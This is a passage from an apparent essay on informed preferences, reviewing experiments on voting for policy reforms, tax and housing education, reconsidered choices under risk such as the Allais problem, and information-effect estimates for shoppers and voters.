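| Support for the reform | – | 27.5% | 41.7% | 70% |

A pessimist might plan to cooperate after the reform but expect the other player to keep defecting. This voter expects 2 points under the tax, less than the 5 they get now. With priority incentives they expect 7 or 11, so they vote for the reform. The other player reasons the same way, so both cooperate, and the prize isn't awarded because neither cooperates alone. Ghidoni and colleagues compare this to countries that give registered organ donors priority if they need an organ themselves. Someone who doubts that others will register then has even more reason to register.

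The tax with priority did less well than pure priority partly because many voters were too optimistic about the game they were already playing. Suppose a voter thinks that half of the other players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting then looks worth (11 + 5) / 2 = 8 points. Cooperating under the tax with priority pays 8 at most, so the reform offers this voter nothing. Under pure priority it pays at least 9. Across the three reforms, nearly two thirds of those who voted against change were both too pessimistic about the reform and too optimistic about the existing game. (The pure version removed the taxes and also raised the prize from 5 points to 8, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.)

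Pure priority won even though about 77 per cent of those voting on it underestimated how much people would cooperate under it, compared with about 53 per cent of those voting on the plain tax. Voters on pure priority expected more cooperation on average than voters on the plain tax (79 against 68 per cent), but even among voters with similar forecasts, support was higher for pure priority. About 30 per cent voted against it, and this share hardly changed when they voted again five rounds later.

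This makes votes harder to interpret. Most of these people chose the reform they would have chosen with an accurate forecast, so their stated and informed preferences agree, but many of them agree by luck. They would probably vote against an ordinary tax next time. Dal Bó and colleagues found that voters will support a change that pays them directly but leaves them worse off once everybody has adjusted, so a politician could use the same technique to win support for harmful policies.

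For policies with good equilibrium effects, though, designing around the error may be easier than correcting it. Ghidoni and colleagues cite work by Douenne and Fabre in France, where opponents of a carbon tax were pessimistic about its cost to them and its effect on pollution. A carbon tax has the same structure as the tax in the experiments. People feel the higher prices directly, but the benefit comes from millions of others changing their behaviour.

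### Teaching people how taxes work

The students in these games all wanted more points, so a better forecast was enough to change their votes. With real policies, people also disagree about goals, so a better causal model may matter less.

In *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stantcheva (2021) surveyed representative samples of Americans about income and estate taxes and randomly assigned some of them to watch short instructional videos. For the income tax, an "efficiency" video explained how higher taxes might lead people to work less, hide income, give up looking for a job or move to another state. A "redistribution" video showed how unequal incomes are and how progressive taxes can reduce the inequality. An "economist" video combined the two and ended with a pair of scales to show that the right tax system balances benefits against costs.

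The efficiency video changed people's causal models. Those who watched it expected stronger reactions to taxes and were more likely to think that taxing high incomes hurts the economy. But it had no significant effect on which taxes they supported. The redistribution video raised support for progressive income taxes by about 23 per cent of the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and the combined video raised it by about 18 per cent, even though it also explained the economic costs.

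In Stantcheva's survey, trust in government accounted for 23 per cent of the gap between Republicans and Democrats on income tax. The views that inequality is not a serious problem and that high earners are entitled to keep their income accounted for 21 per cent each, and the belief that higher taxes hurt the economy for only 7 per cent. So a Republican and a Democrat who agreed about how taxes affect work would probably still disagree about taxes. These are correlations, though, and Stantcheva notes that people may adopt beliefs to fit their party's policies.

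Causal models may still matter here. The efficiency video presented its effects only as possibilities and gave no figures, and a voter who learns that a tax *could* reduce work has no reason to change sides unless they think the reduction would be large. The redistribution video also made a causal claim, that taxes can reduce inequality. But it included facts about who earns what and an argument that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so its effect can't be attributed to the causal claim alone.

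Democrats and Republicans in the survey shared some causal errors, so those errors don't cancel out in a vote. Both groups tended to agree that cutting taxes on the middle class would raise revenue, a claim for which Stantcheva finds no convincing evidence.

### Housing

Housing is a better case for testing causal models, because most people want the same outcome. In surveys of American cities and suburbs, Christopher Elmendorf, Clayton Nall and Stan Oklobdzija found that nearly all renters, and even a majority of homeowners, would like local prices and rents to be lower. Economists broadly agree that building more homes would help. But only about 30 to 40 per cent of respondents thought that a 10 per cent increase in a region's housing would lower prices and rents. The same people generally understood that more supply lowers prices in other markets.

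In *The Folk Economics of Housing* (2025), Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija report that people hold these beliefs weakly and often change their answers when asked again. People are more consistent in blaming developers and landlords, and large majorities in both parties favour price controls and restrictions on these supposed culprits. This blame is also a causal model, and it leads to different policies. To someone who believes greedy landlords cause high rents, letting developers build more looks like rewarding the people responsible.

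The three researchers then tested whether teaching people about housing markets would change their views, in *Do Housing Supply Skeptics Learn?* (2024). Several short lessons improved people's understanding of these markets and raised their support for looser building rules, by roughly 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations. Homeowners changed their views about as much as renters did. This suggests that many homeowners who oppose building are not just protecting the value of their homes, since a homeowner with that aim should become more opposed on learning that new housing lowers prices. However, the most effective lesson was an advocacy group's video, which may have persuaded people by means other than improving their understanding.

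### Better choices or just different ones

In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (2022), Sandro Ambuehl, B. Douglas Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi developed a way to distinguish understanding from persuasion. They studied compound interest, where people know how much they are investing but often misjudge how much it will grow. Participants valued the same future payment twice, once when told its amount and date, and once when told the sum invested, the interest rate and the length of the investment. Anyone who understands compound interest should value the two equally, however patient they are. The difference between the two valuations therefore measures the person's error, and the researchers don't have to decide how much anyone ought to save.

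If $10 is invested at 1 per cent a day, it grows to about $20 in 72 days. Suppose that Ann and Bob would each give up $15 today for $20 in 72 days. Ann underestimates compound interest and values the investment at $12, which is $3 too low. Bob overestimates it and values the investment at $17, which is $2 too high. A lecture encouraging people to save might raise both valuations by $3. Ann's valuation would then be correct, but Bob's error would grow to $5, so the average error would still be $2.50. A researcher who looked only at how much people were willing to invest would conclude that the lecture had succeeded.

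In the experiment, two educational programmes had similar effects on people's test scores and on the direction of their choices, but only one reduced the average size of their errors. A lesson can therefore change what people want and improve their test scores without bringing them closer to their informed preference. The housing and tax experiments have no comparable measure of error, because there is no plainly worded version of "build more homes" to compare a person's answer with.

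Students' preferences about how to learn can also depend on a causal model. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems influence what people want, mention that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences and that correcting them changes those preferences. They cite their own research with two colleagues on high-school students who looked down on block-based programming, in which beginners snap blocks together instead of typing code. A student who thinks that blocks can never lead to real software has a reason to avoid them. Northwestern University's *Is block based coding childish* reports that such beliefs can change when students see evidence against them, such as professional mobile apps built with blocks. The research mainly traced where the students' views came from, so it offers less evidence of how much a correction changes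 what students choose.

### The illusion of understanding

People often don't notice that their causal model is wrong, or that they hardly have one. Psychologists have found that people think they understand everyday devices such as zips and toilets until they have to explain how the devices work. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied this to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked Americans how well they understood policies such as a flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, then had them explain, step by step, how a policy would produce its effects.

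After trying to explain how a policy worked, people rated their understanding of it lower and took more moderate positions. People who instead listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy did not become more moderate. In a further experiment, those who had explained how a policy worked were less willing to donate to a group campaigning on their side. It is easy to give a reason such as "it's only fair" without a causal model, but trying to explain how the policy works exposes the missing steps.

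The result about moderation has not replicated well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again felt they understood a policy less after trying to explain it, but their positions didn't become significantly more moderate. So the illusion of understanding seems to be real, but its link to extreme positions is doubtful.

Even if the original result were sound, becoming more moderate would not be the same as correcting a mistake. A voter in the tax game might try to explain how other players would respond and find that they have no idea. If they treat every increase in cooperation from 0 to 100 points as equally likely, they expect an average increase of 50 points, so G = 0 and they are perfectly moderate. With the right causal model, they would clearly favour the tax. Asking people for an explanation can show them that they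 need a better model, but someone still has to supply it.

### When experts disagree

For many policies, nobody can supply an agreed causal model. Economists have argued for decades about how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates. A researcher can teach voters that employers might respond by hiring fewer people, much as Stantcheva used a video to teach that people might work less, but can't tell them the true size of the effect. If a voter's preference depends on that size, researchers have no agreed correction to offer.

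Kanwal and Tran propose a rule that an AI system that influences what people want should not increase the factual errors behind those wants, and may help to reduce them where there is reliable evidence. They measure error against "an appropriate evidential standard", but admit that it can be uncertain what counts as an error, so they recommend caution where the evidence is thin. This caution seems right, though it leaves open what the informed preference is in such cases.

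Sometimes the experts' disagreement doesn't matter. Suppose a voter would support the tax in the game if it raised cooperation by more than 50 points. If one expert said it would raise cooperation by 60 points and another said 90, the voter could support it without deciding whom to believe. Researchers could look for such cases by asking people how large an effect would change their minds and then checking whether the experts' estimates all fall on one side of that number.

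If the experts said 40 and 80 points instead, the tax would be worth −0.6 by the first estimate and +1.8 by the second. A voter who trusted the experts equally would value it at +0.6 and support it. A voter who put three quarters of their trust in the expert who said 40 would be indifferent, and anyone who trusted that expert more would vote against it. Two voters could want the same things and know the same evidence, yet vote differently because they weigh the experts differently. Both preferences would be informed, but each would depend on a judgement that nobody can yet show to be mistaken.

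To correct wrong causal models, Ghidoni and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and gradual introduction, so that voters can watch how others adjust to a policy. This should work when people respond to the policy one at a time, as when they decide whether to register as organ donors. It works less well when the effect depends on scale. For example, one new block of flats is too small to show how increasing a city's housing by a tenth would affect rents.

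## Experiments that let people reconsider their choices

Limited deliberation is harder to correct in an experiment than a false belief or a wrong causal model, because people may already know everything a researcher could tell them. But the researcher can show people where their choices conflict, as with the circular preferences about ice cream, pie and cake, and ask whether they want to change anything.

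In most experiments that let people reconsider their choices, people make a series of choices and the researcher shows them where these conflict with a general rule, such as transitivity, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They can then change a choice, drop the rule, or keep both. A person who changes the choice seems to regard it as a mistake, and a person who drops the rule seems to have meant the choice all along. Keeping both is harder to interpret, because people may be tired, miss the conflict, or think the rule is a good one with exceptions.

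### The Allais choices

Most of this research is about risk, and its most famous example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In his example, you will draw one of 100 tickets at random. You choose first between A and B, and then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
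| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A, because they would rather have a certain $1 million than run even a small risk of getting nothing. The same people often choose D, because a 10 per cent chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. These choices break the independence rule, which says that what two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

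The conflict also shows up in the arithmetic of expected utility. Let u be the value a person puts on a sum of money, with u($0) = 0. Preferring A to B means that

u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m),

which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m). Preferring D to C means exactly the opposite, so no way of valuing money makes both choices best.

Another version of the problem scales the chances down. Someone might prefer $23 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $30, but prefer a 16 per cent chance of $30 to a 20 per cent chance of $23. In the second choice, each chance of winning is a fifth of what it was in the first, as if you had to win a one-in-five draw before facing the original choice. Economists call the tendency to take more risk in the second choice the common ratio effect.

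The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice included a version of the independence rule, broke that rule himself when Allais put questions like these to him in Paris in 1952. On reflection he changed his mind, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were not an error. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed million, while someone who picks D and wins nothing would almost certainly have won nothing with C either.

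### Arguing with people

In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage did. They had 29 people choose between Allais's options, gave each an argument against the choices they had made, and asked them to choose again. Most of those who had broken the rule broke it again, though the sample was small and the money was imaginary.

Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the test with 147 people in Germany, using small sums that participants could really win. Sixty people broke the rule before reading the arguments and 61 did afterwards, but many people had changed their minds. Of the 60 who first broke the rule, 32 switched to following it after reading Savage's case for it. Of the 87 who first followed the rule, 33 switched to breaking it after reading Allais's case against it.

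Over half of the people in the first group gave up breaking the rule when they heard why they should. On its own, this would have looked like good evidence that breaking the rule is usually a mistake, but the second group makes it much less convincing. People did seem to regard one kind of choice as a mistake. Some had broken the rule in the direction that Allais's argument doesn't defend, by making the equivalent of choices B and C. Sixteen of them switched to following the rule, and only two people moved the other way.

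### Letting people pick the rules

People may give in to an argument because it comes from the researcher. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore had people choose their own rules before making any other choices. They showed 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, a series of rules drawn as diagrams in which each coloured circle stood for some lottery. For each rule, participants could either let the rule make a certain kind of choice for them or make that choice themselves. Any of these decisions could determine their earnings.

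Six of the rules were standard ones from economics, and another six were their opposites. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer Z to X. The students then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules in them. Finally, the students saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices, and could change either, both or neither.

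On average, about 85 per cent of students selected each standard rule, and about 10 per cent selected its opposite. But students who had selected a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for students who hadn't selected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The table shows the outcomes of the conflicts as percentages. The rows don't always add up to 100 because some students changed their choices but were still in conflict with the rule, or changed both their choices and the rule.

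| Rule | What it requires | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same options come up again | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick X from X, Y and Z, pick X from X and Y | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | If you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, prefer X to Z | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Branch independence | Ignore a swap of one shared outcome for another | 55 | 0 | 41 |
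| Independence | Ignore the mixing of both options with the same third lottery | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Dominance | Take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six standard rules | | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| All six opposites | | 20 | 35 | 33 |

(Allais's choices between A, B, C and D test what this table calls branch independence, and the choices with $23 and $30 test independence.)

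A typical conflict over irrelevant alternatives involves three lotteries: a 20 per cent chance of $10, a 40 per cent chance of $6, and a 20 per cent chance of $7. A student might pick the $10 lottery from all three, but pick the $6 lottery when the $7 one is missing. The $7 lottery is worse than the $10 one, which offers a larger prize at the same odds, so it is odd for its presence to affect the choice. Students who saw that they had done this usually changed one of their choices.

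Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the standard rules are mistakes by people's own standards. When students resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they changed their choices rather than dropping the rule 79 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for rules that stated the opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck are less sure how to interpret the conflicts that students left unresolved. Fatigue may partly explain them. In a version of the experiment where it cost $1 to make one's own choice instead of using a rule, students left 33 per cent of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at their last.

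A follow-up with 500 people online gives less support to their conclusion. It tested only independence. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, but they changed them to fit its opposite just as often, so these changes are poor evidence that they accept the rule. People who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to drop it (36 against 17 per cent), while people who did better were about equally likely to do either. One would not expect this if the revisions came from clear thinking, although those who did worse may have had more real mistakes to correct.

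### Which rules hold up

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data one rule at a time. The original analysis treated every conflict as an independent observation, so students with many conflicts counted for more, as did rules that the experiment tested more often. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated, for each student and rule, the share of violations that the student corrected by changing choices:

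correction rate = (violations before − violations after) / violations before.

They then compared this rate between each standard rule and its opposite. For irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, students corrected violations of the standard rule more often than violations of its opposite. For the other four rules, including independence and dominance, there was no significant difference.

The evidence on the other four rules varies in strength. The evidence against independence is fairly good, because the online sample was large and people treated the rule and its opposite alike. The evidence on consistency is very weak, because hardly anyone selected its opposite and there were only seven conflicts for comparison. Students changed their choices in 79 per cent of conflicts with the standard rule, so they probably did regard breaking it as a mistake.

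Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. They found the same pattern, but it was much weaker. On average, people corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the rule and 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite, compared with 71 and 17 per cent in the original laboratory data. About half of them had initially selected the opposite rule, which suggests that many hadn't understood the rules or didn't mind who made the choice.

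People who don't correct violations of independence may understand the rule and reject it, as Allais did, or they may not see that they have broken it. Bayle and colleagues suggest both explanations at different points, but the two have opposite implications. If people reject the rule, their choices already reflect what they want, whereas if they can't see the conflict, the experiment hasn't really given them a chance to reconsider.

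Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tried to give people a fairer chance to reject the rules. They suspected that the silly opposites had made the standard rules look better than they were, so they left the opposites out, and they called each rule a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. Their 349 participants in Bonn also reviewed all the choices related to a rule together, whether or not these broke it. And they chose between lotteries where there might be a reason to break the rule, such as these two:

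| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent. The first is therefore better under the dominance rule. However, someone who takes the first lottery and lands in the last column gets nothing and knows that they could have had €30. A person who hates regret might therefore choose the second.

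In the two main versions of the experiment, people saw what both lotteries would pay in each case, and 52 per cent violated dominance at least once. In a third version, people saw only a list of each lottery's prizes and the chance of each prize, and nobody violated dominance. The list may have made the better lottery obvious, or it may have hidden the comparison that leads to regret.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person went on breaking the rule and didn't endorse it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions were intentional. The result depends a lot on which people are included. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who selected a rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell from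 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity and by a similar amount for the other three rules they tested.

It makes sense to include people who never endorsed a rule, since they are the most likely to reject it, but declining to have a rule applied to one's choices is weak evidence of rejecting it. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, people who agree with a rule and expect to follow it anyway have little reason to have it applied for them. Someone who declined the rule, broke it by accident and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything would count as an intentional violator. In about 70 per cent of the intentional cases, people had not changed their minds about the rule since the start, so some of these cases could be due to inattention, and the 70 per cent figure is probably too high. Only about 23 per cent of people in the two main versions were clear intentional violators, 11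 per cent clearly made only mistakes, and more than half had a mixed or unclear record.

### Choices about retirement

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) argue that people's reconsidered choices are closer to their idealised preferences, meaning what they would want with full deliberation and no errors of reasoning. They cite Railton and Smith, among others. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary investments that would determine how much they could spend each year after the age of 65.

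The students answered some questions in two forms. One form might offer a 50 per cent chance of entering a second draw with a 50 per cent chance of a prize, and the other a 25 per cent chance of the same prize. Of the students who took part twice, about 26 per cent at first answered the two forms of a question like this differently. The researchers then showed students both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both questions or differently. Students could then change one answer, both or neither.

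The researchers also broke the independence rule down into six simpler ones, because it is hard to understand for anyone who hasn't studied economics. This was a sensible response to the worry that people don't notice when they violate the rule. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4 per cent at the start to 8.4 per cent at the end. Circular preferences fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of possible cases.

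The exception among the six rules was the one that says a choice shouldn't depend on what might have happened but didn't. Students broke it about as often at the end as at the start. This fits Allais's defence of A and D and the role of regret in the Bonn lotteries, both of which depend on what might have been. So people may accept most parts of the independence rule and still reject one.

About half of the opportunities to revise involved answers that had been consistent all along. The students changed only 1.9 per cent of these answers, compared with 46 per cent of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing answers just because someone had asked them to look again. They may still have changed some because they thought a sensible person would be consistent, and since the money was imaginary, doing so had no financial consequences.

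### Three ways to spot a bad choice

Asking people to reconsider isn't always practical, so economists have looked for signs that a choice was poor. Bernheim and colleagues compared three methods of doing this in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

The main experiment used choices such as $23 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $30. The certain amount was $1 more than the gamble's average payout in half of the choices and $1 less in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average payout would choose the safer option half the time. People who filled in a table of the odds and prizes before each choice chose the safer option 74 per cent of the time, and did so 15 percentage points less often when the researchers divided all the chances by five. They showed both caution over small sums and the common ratio effect, and the researchers wanted to know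 whether either was a mistake.

The first method was to check the tables for specific misunderstandings. About 11 per cent contained errors. Both patterns were *stronger* when people had filled in the table correctly, so by this test the patterns aren't due to misunderstanding.

Bernheim and colleagues checked how many errors the test misses by using similar tasks with no risk. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, so the right choice was the bag with the larger amount, but people had to calculate the amounts, for example by multiplying 0.8 by $30. The test was informative, since people chose correctly 97 per cent of the time after a correct table and 65 per cent of the time after an incorrect one. But about a quarter of the wrong choices followed a correct table. Some people seem to have distrusted their own arithmetic and avoided the option that needed it. The test would probably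 miss more errors in risky choices, where there is more to misunderstand.

The second method uses people's confidence in their choices to identify mistakes, and it implies that the mistake is to take the risk. When people rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, they chose the safe option only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for other choices, and the common ratio effect was reversed.

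The third method, pattern matching, tests whether the same behaviour appears in the tasks without risk, where it can only be an error. People who hadn't filled in tables beforehand chose the "safe" option in 64 per cent of these tasks, although it was the right answer in only 50 per cent. They also showed a version of the common ratio effect. Under this method, caution therefore counts as the mistake.

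| Method | Warning sign | Verdict on caution and the common ratio effect | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for misunderstandings | Errors about odds or prizes | Not due to the errors it detects | Misses many errors |
| Confidence | A rating below 50 | It is a mistake *not* to show them | Low confidence often just reflects risk |
| Pattern matching | The same pattern in tasks without risk | Mistakes | People thought that these tasks were risky |

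Bernheim and colleagues then examined why the last two methods disagreed. They asked 600 new people to explain their lack of confidence in their choices. For half of the risky choices they doubted, the main reason was that the option they had picked might turn out badly, which is true of any gamble, even a wise one. The main reason implied a poor decision, such as not having understood the options, for only 22 per cent of these choices.

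Pattern matching had a different problem, because many people had mistaken the tasks without risk for gambles. In another experiment, a red box reminded people that these tasks involved no risk, and the "safe" share was only 56 per cent, while in choices with real risk it was still 77 per cent. So most of the resemblance between the two kinds of task came from people mistaking the tasks without risk for gambles.

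So there is little evidence that the common ratio effect is a mistake. The misunderstandings that the test detects don't explain it, and the evidence from pattern matching mostly disappears once people realise which tasks are risky. But none of these methods reliably identifies people who understand the options and fail to think their choice through, which is the problem reconsideration experiments are meant to address.

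### What a revised choice reveals

People might revise a choice because they have found out what they wanted all along, because they have only now made up their minds, or because they think the researcher expects it. The last possibility is the easiest to test, by also presenting the opposite of the standard rule. Both rules come from the same researcher in the same format, so people who just want to please should adjust to either one as readily. In the experiment by Bayle and colleagues, this comparison leaves 14 of the 21 percentage points attributable to the appeal of the standard rule itself. That figure may still be too high, because people can also tell from an absurd rule which one the researcher favours. A better comparison might be a rule that sounds sensible but that economists don't regard as a requirement of rationality, such as always choosing the lottery with the larger top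 prize.

Researchers can also let people review choices that were already consistent, which shows how often they change their answers for no good reason. Letting people drop the rule or keep the conflict makes it less obvious what the researcher wants, and using real money means that people may lose some if they change a choice just to please the researcher. Some researchers let people revise without mentioning a rule. According to Herweg and colleagues, people in these studies also tend to become more consistent with expected utility, which suggests that pressure from the researcher doesn't fully explain the revisions.

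It is much harder to tell whether people are discovering a preference or forming one. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the choices that broke the rule had "troubled me most", and that they had changed all of them to follow it. This person may have had no preference between those lotteries and used the rule to choose. That would fit Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection that there may be no inner rational agent whose preferences we could uncover.

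Benjamin and colleagues estimate that, after students reconsidered their choices, the random variation in those choices fell by 70 per cent, while the students' average willingness to take risks showed no systematic change. We would expect this if the students already had stable preferences and reconsidering removed careless errors. But it could also happen if students with no firm preference picked one of their conflicting answers more or less at random and changed the others to match.

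Researchers could test whether reconsidering reveals preferences or creates them by varying the order in which people reconsider their choices. For example, they could ask half of a group with circular preferences about desserts to look again at pie and cake first, and the other half to start with cake and ice cream. Both halves should end up with much the same favourites if there is a preference to discover. If the favourites depend on which pair people started with, the exercise is creating at least some of the preferences. Humphrey and Kruse's experiment comes close to such a test, but it gave people the argument against their own first choice rather than one picked at random, so we can't tell whether the same person would have chosen differently after reading the other argument.

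A preference that someone forms while reconsidering can still be a good guide to what they want from then on. A financial adviser could show clients where their choices conflict and let them decide how to resolve the conflicts. Applying the results to people who haven't been through the exercise is riskier. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that if someone wants their choices to satisfy independence, a policymaker might make them better off by giving them an option that fits the rule, even if they would not have chosen it. That would require the person to have already had the corrected preference, and independence is one of the rules for which the evidence that people do is weakest.

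## Estimates that take informed people as the benchmark

An experiment can show what people want after a correction, but only for those who take part. To estimate what a whole electorate would want if it were informed, researchers usually compare the preferences of well-informed people with those of similar people who know less. Political scientists call the difference between a group's measured opinion and its estimated informed opinion an information effect. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that informed people differ from similar uninformed people only in their information.

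### How the estimates work

Suppose a town is considering a charge for driving into the centre. Researchers survey 1,000 residents, half of whom drive to work and half of whom take the bus. They give everyone a short quiz and ask whether they support the charge.

| | Low scorers | Support among them | High scorers | Support among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 200 | 40% | 300 | 30% |
| Bus users | 400 | 40% | 100 | 80% |

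At present 410 of the 1,000 residents support the charge. Support among the 400 high scorers is 42.5 per cent, but the researchers can't take that as the informed preference, because three quarters of the high scorers are drivers. Instead, they suppose that every driver would answer as the high-scoring drivers do, and every bus user as the high-scoring bus users do. Then 150 drivers and 400 bus users would be in favour, a majority of 55 per cent, so the information effect is 14 points.

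Individual residents would move further, on average, than the net shift of 14 points. The low-scoring drivers become 10 points less likely to support the charge and the low-scoring bus users 40 points more likely, so the average shift, ignoring direction, is 18 points. The net shift is smaller because the two groups' changes partly cancel out.

Real surveys record too many traits for a table like this, so researchers fit an equation such as

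p = f(a + bK + cX + dKX).

Here p is the probability that a person supports the policy, K is their knowledge score from 0 to 1, and X is a personal trait, such as taking the bus. The function f keeps p between 0 and 1. The last term, called an interaction, allows the effect of knowledge to vary with X. The town's figures fit the equation without f, with a = 0.4, b = −0.1, c = 0 and d = 0.5. The researchers then set K to 1 for everyone, leave X unchanged, and average the new values of p.

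### Pharmacists and chefs

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, which had the same dose of the same active ingredient. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2014) used several years of household purchase records to find out who pays extra for national brands. The average shopper chose a national brand of headache remedy 26 per cent of the time, and pharmacists 9 per cent. For salt, sugar and baking soda, the national brands' share was 40 per cent for the average shopper and 23 per cent for chefs. The chefs' share was 12 percentage points lower than that of demographically similar people who weren't chefs.

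To read these gaps as mistakes, we have to assume that a brand's true benefits, including the comfort of a familiar name, are the same for experts as for everyone else. Bronnenberg and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and test it extensively. They asked shoppers to name the active ingredients of well-known headache remedies. The average shopper got 59 per cent right, registered nurses 85 per cent and pharmacists 89 per cent. Nurses did far better than lawyers, who have more schooling and higher pay, so education alone doesn't explain the scores. Shoppers who got every ingredient right were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than similar shoppers who got none right.

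Free samples or discounts at work probably don't fully explain pharmacists' purchases, because occupation still had a sizeable effect among people who were not currently employed. Health workers also don't seem to be simply thriftier than other people, since they don't buy cheaper salt. The evidence from chefs is harder to interpret, because they also buy more store-brand headache remedies. Some of their knowledge may carry over, as the researchers suggest, or chefs may differ from other shoppers in some way that the data don't capture.

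Being a pharmacist or physician reduced the probability of buying the national brand by about a quarter across 50 health categories, but being a chef reduced it by only about 2 per cent on average across 241 kinds of food and drink. By this benchmark, most people who pay extra for branded food are getting what they would want if they knew more. The researchers calculate that Americans would spend $44 billion less a year if they always bought the store brand when one was available, but much of that extra spending evidently isn't a mistake.

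"Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" estimates that making every shopper for headache remedies as informed as a pharmacist or physician, at current prices, would benefit shoppers by about 4 per cent of what they spend on them. This estimate leaves out the placebo effect. If Bayer relieves a headache better because the person taking it believes in it, a pharmacist's knowledge would remove a real benefit. The shopper would then be like Griffin's untrained eater of caviar, for whom the educated choice isn't the better one.

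### Presidents, parties and policies

Political scientists used this method on voters well before economists applied it to aspirin. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if all of them had been as well informed as the best-informed voters. On average, a voter's actual probability of choosing a candidate differed from the estimate by about ten percentage points. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels later described actual votes as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses. Many of the individual differences cancelled out across the electorate, and none of the six results would have changed. But sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better.

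Scott Althaus's *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998) used American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 to study opinion on policies. It found that polls could make the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would be if everyone were equally well informed. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2022) gives figures from Althaus's 2003 book. Correcting for information shifted collective opinion by an average of 6.5 points and individual opinion by an average of 12.8 points, so about half of the individual movement cancelled out. On questions about how government should work, the correction changed the collective preference nearly half the time.

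The shifts don't all favour one party. On foreign policy, Althaus's informed public was more dovish but also more interventionist. It was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, and more conservative on morality and the limits of government. In Sweden, parties of the right would have gained an average of 2.7 points if voters had been informed. The estimated shifts average 2.3 points per party in six Canadian elections and 3.5 in three European Parliament elections. These shifts are small, but they probably would have changed the outcome of one of the Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. Where there are many parties, information can also move voters between allied parties. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that in one Danish election, doubling voters' knowledge would have almost doubled support for the Conservatives without changing which coalition governed. Simulated votes and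 opinions also differ from actual ones in Brazil, a much younger democracy.

Bryan Caplan used a more demanding benchmark in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He compared how about 1,500 ordinary Americans and 250 economists answered a 1996 survey about what was holding the economy back. The economists were much less worried about foreign competition, machines replacing workers and spending on foreign aid. Since economists tend to have good pay and safe jobs, Caplan adjusted for income, job security, party and ideology. Most of the gap remained, and he attributes it to what economists know. Because the survey asked what causes poor economic performance, the comparison is largely about causal models, unlike a civics quiz.

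### Brexit and the "will of the people"

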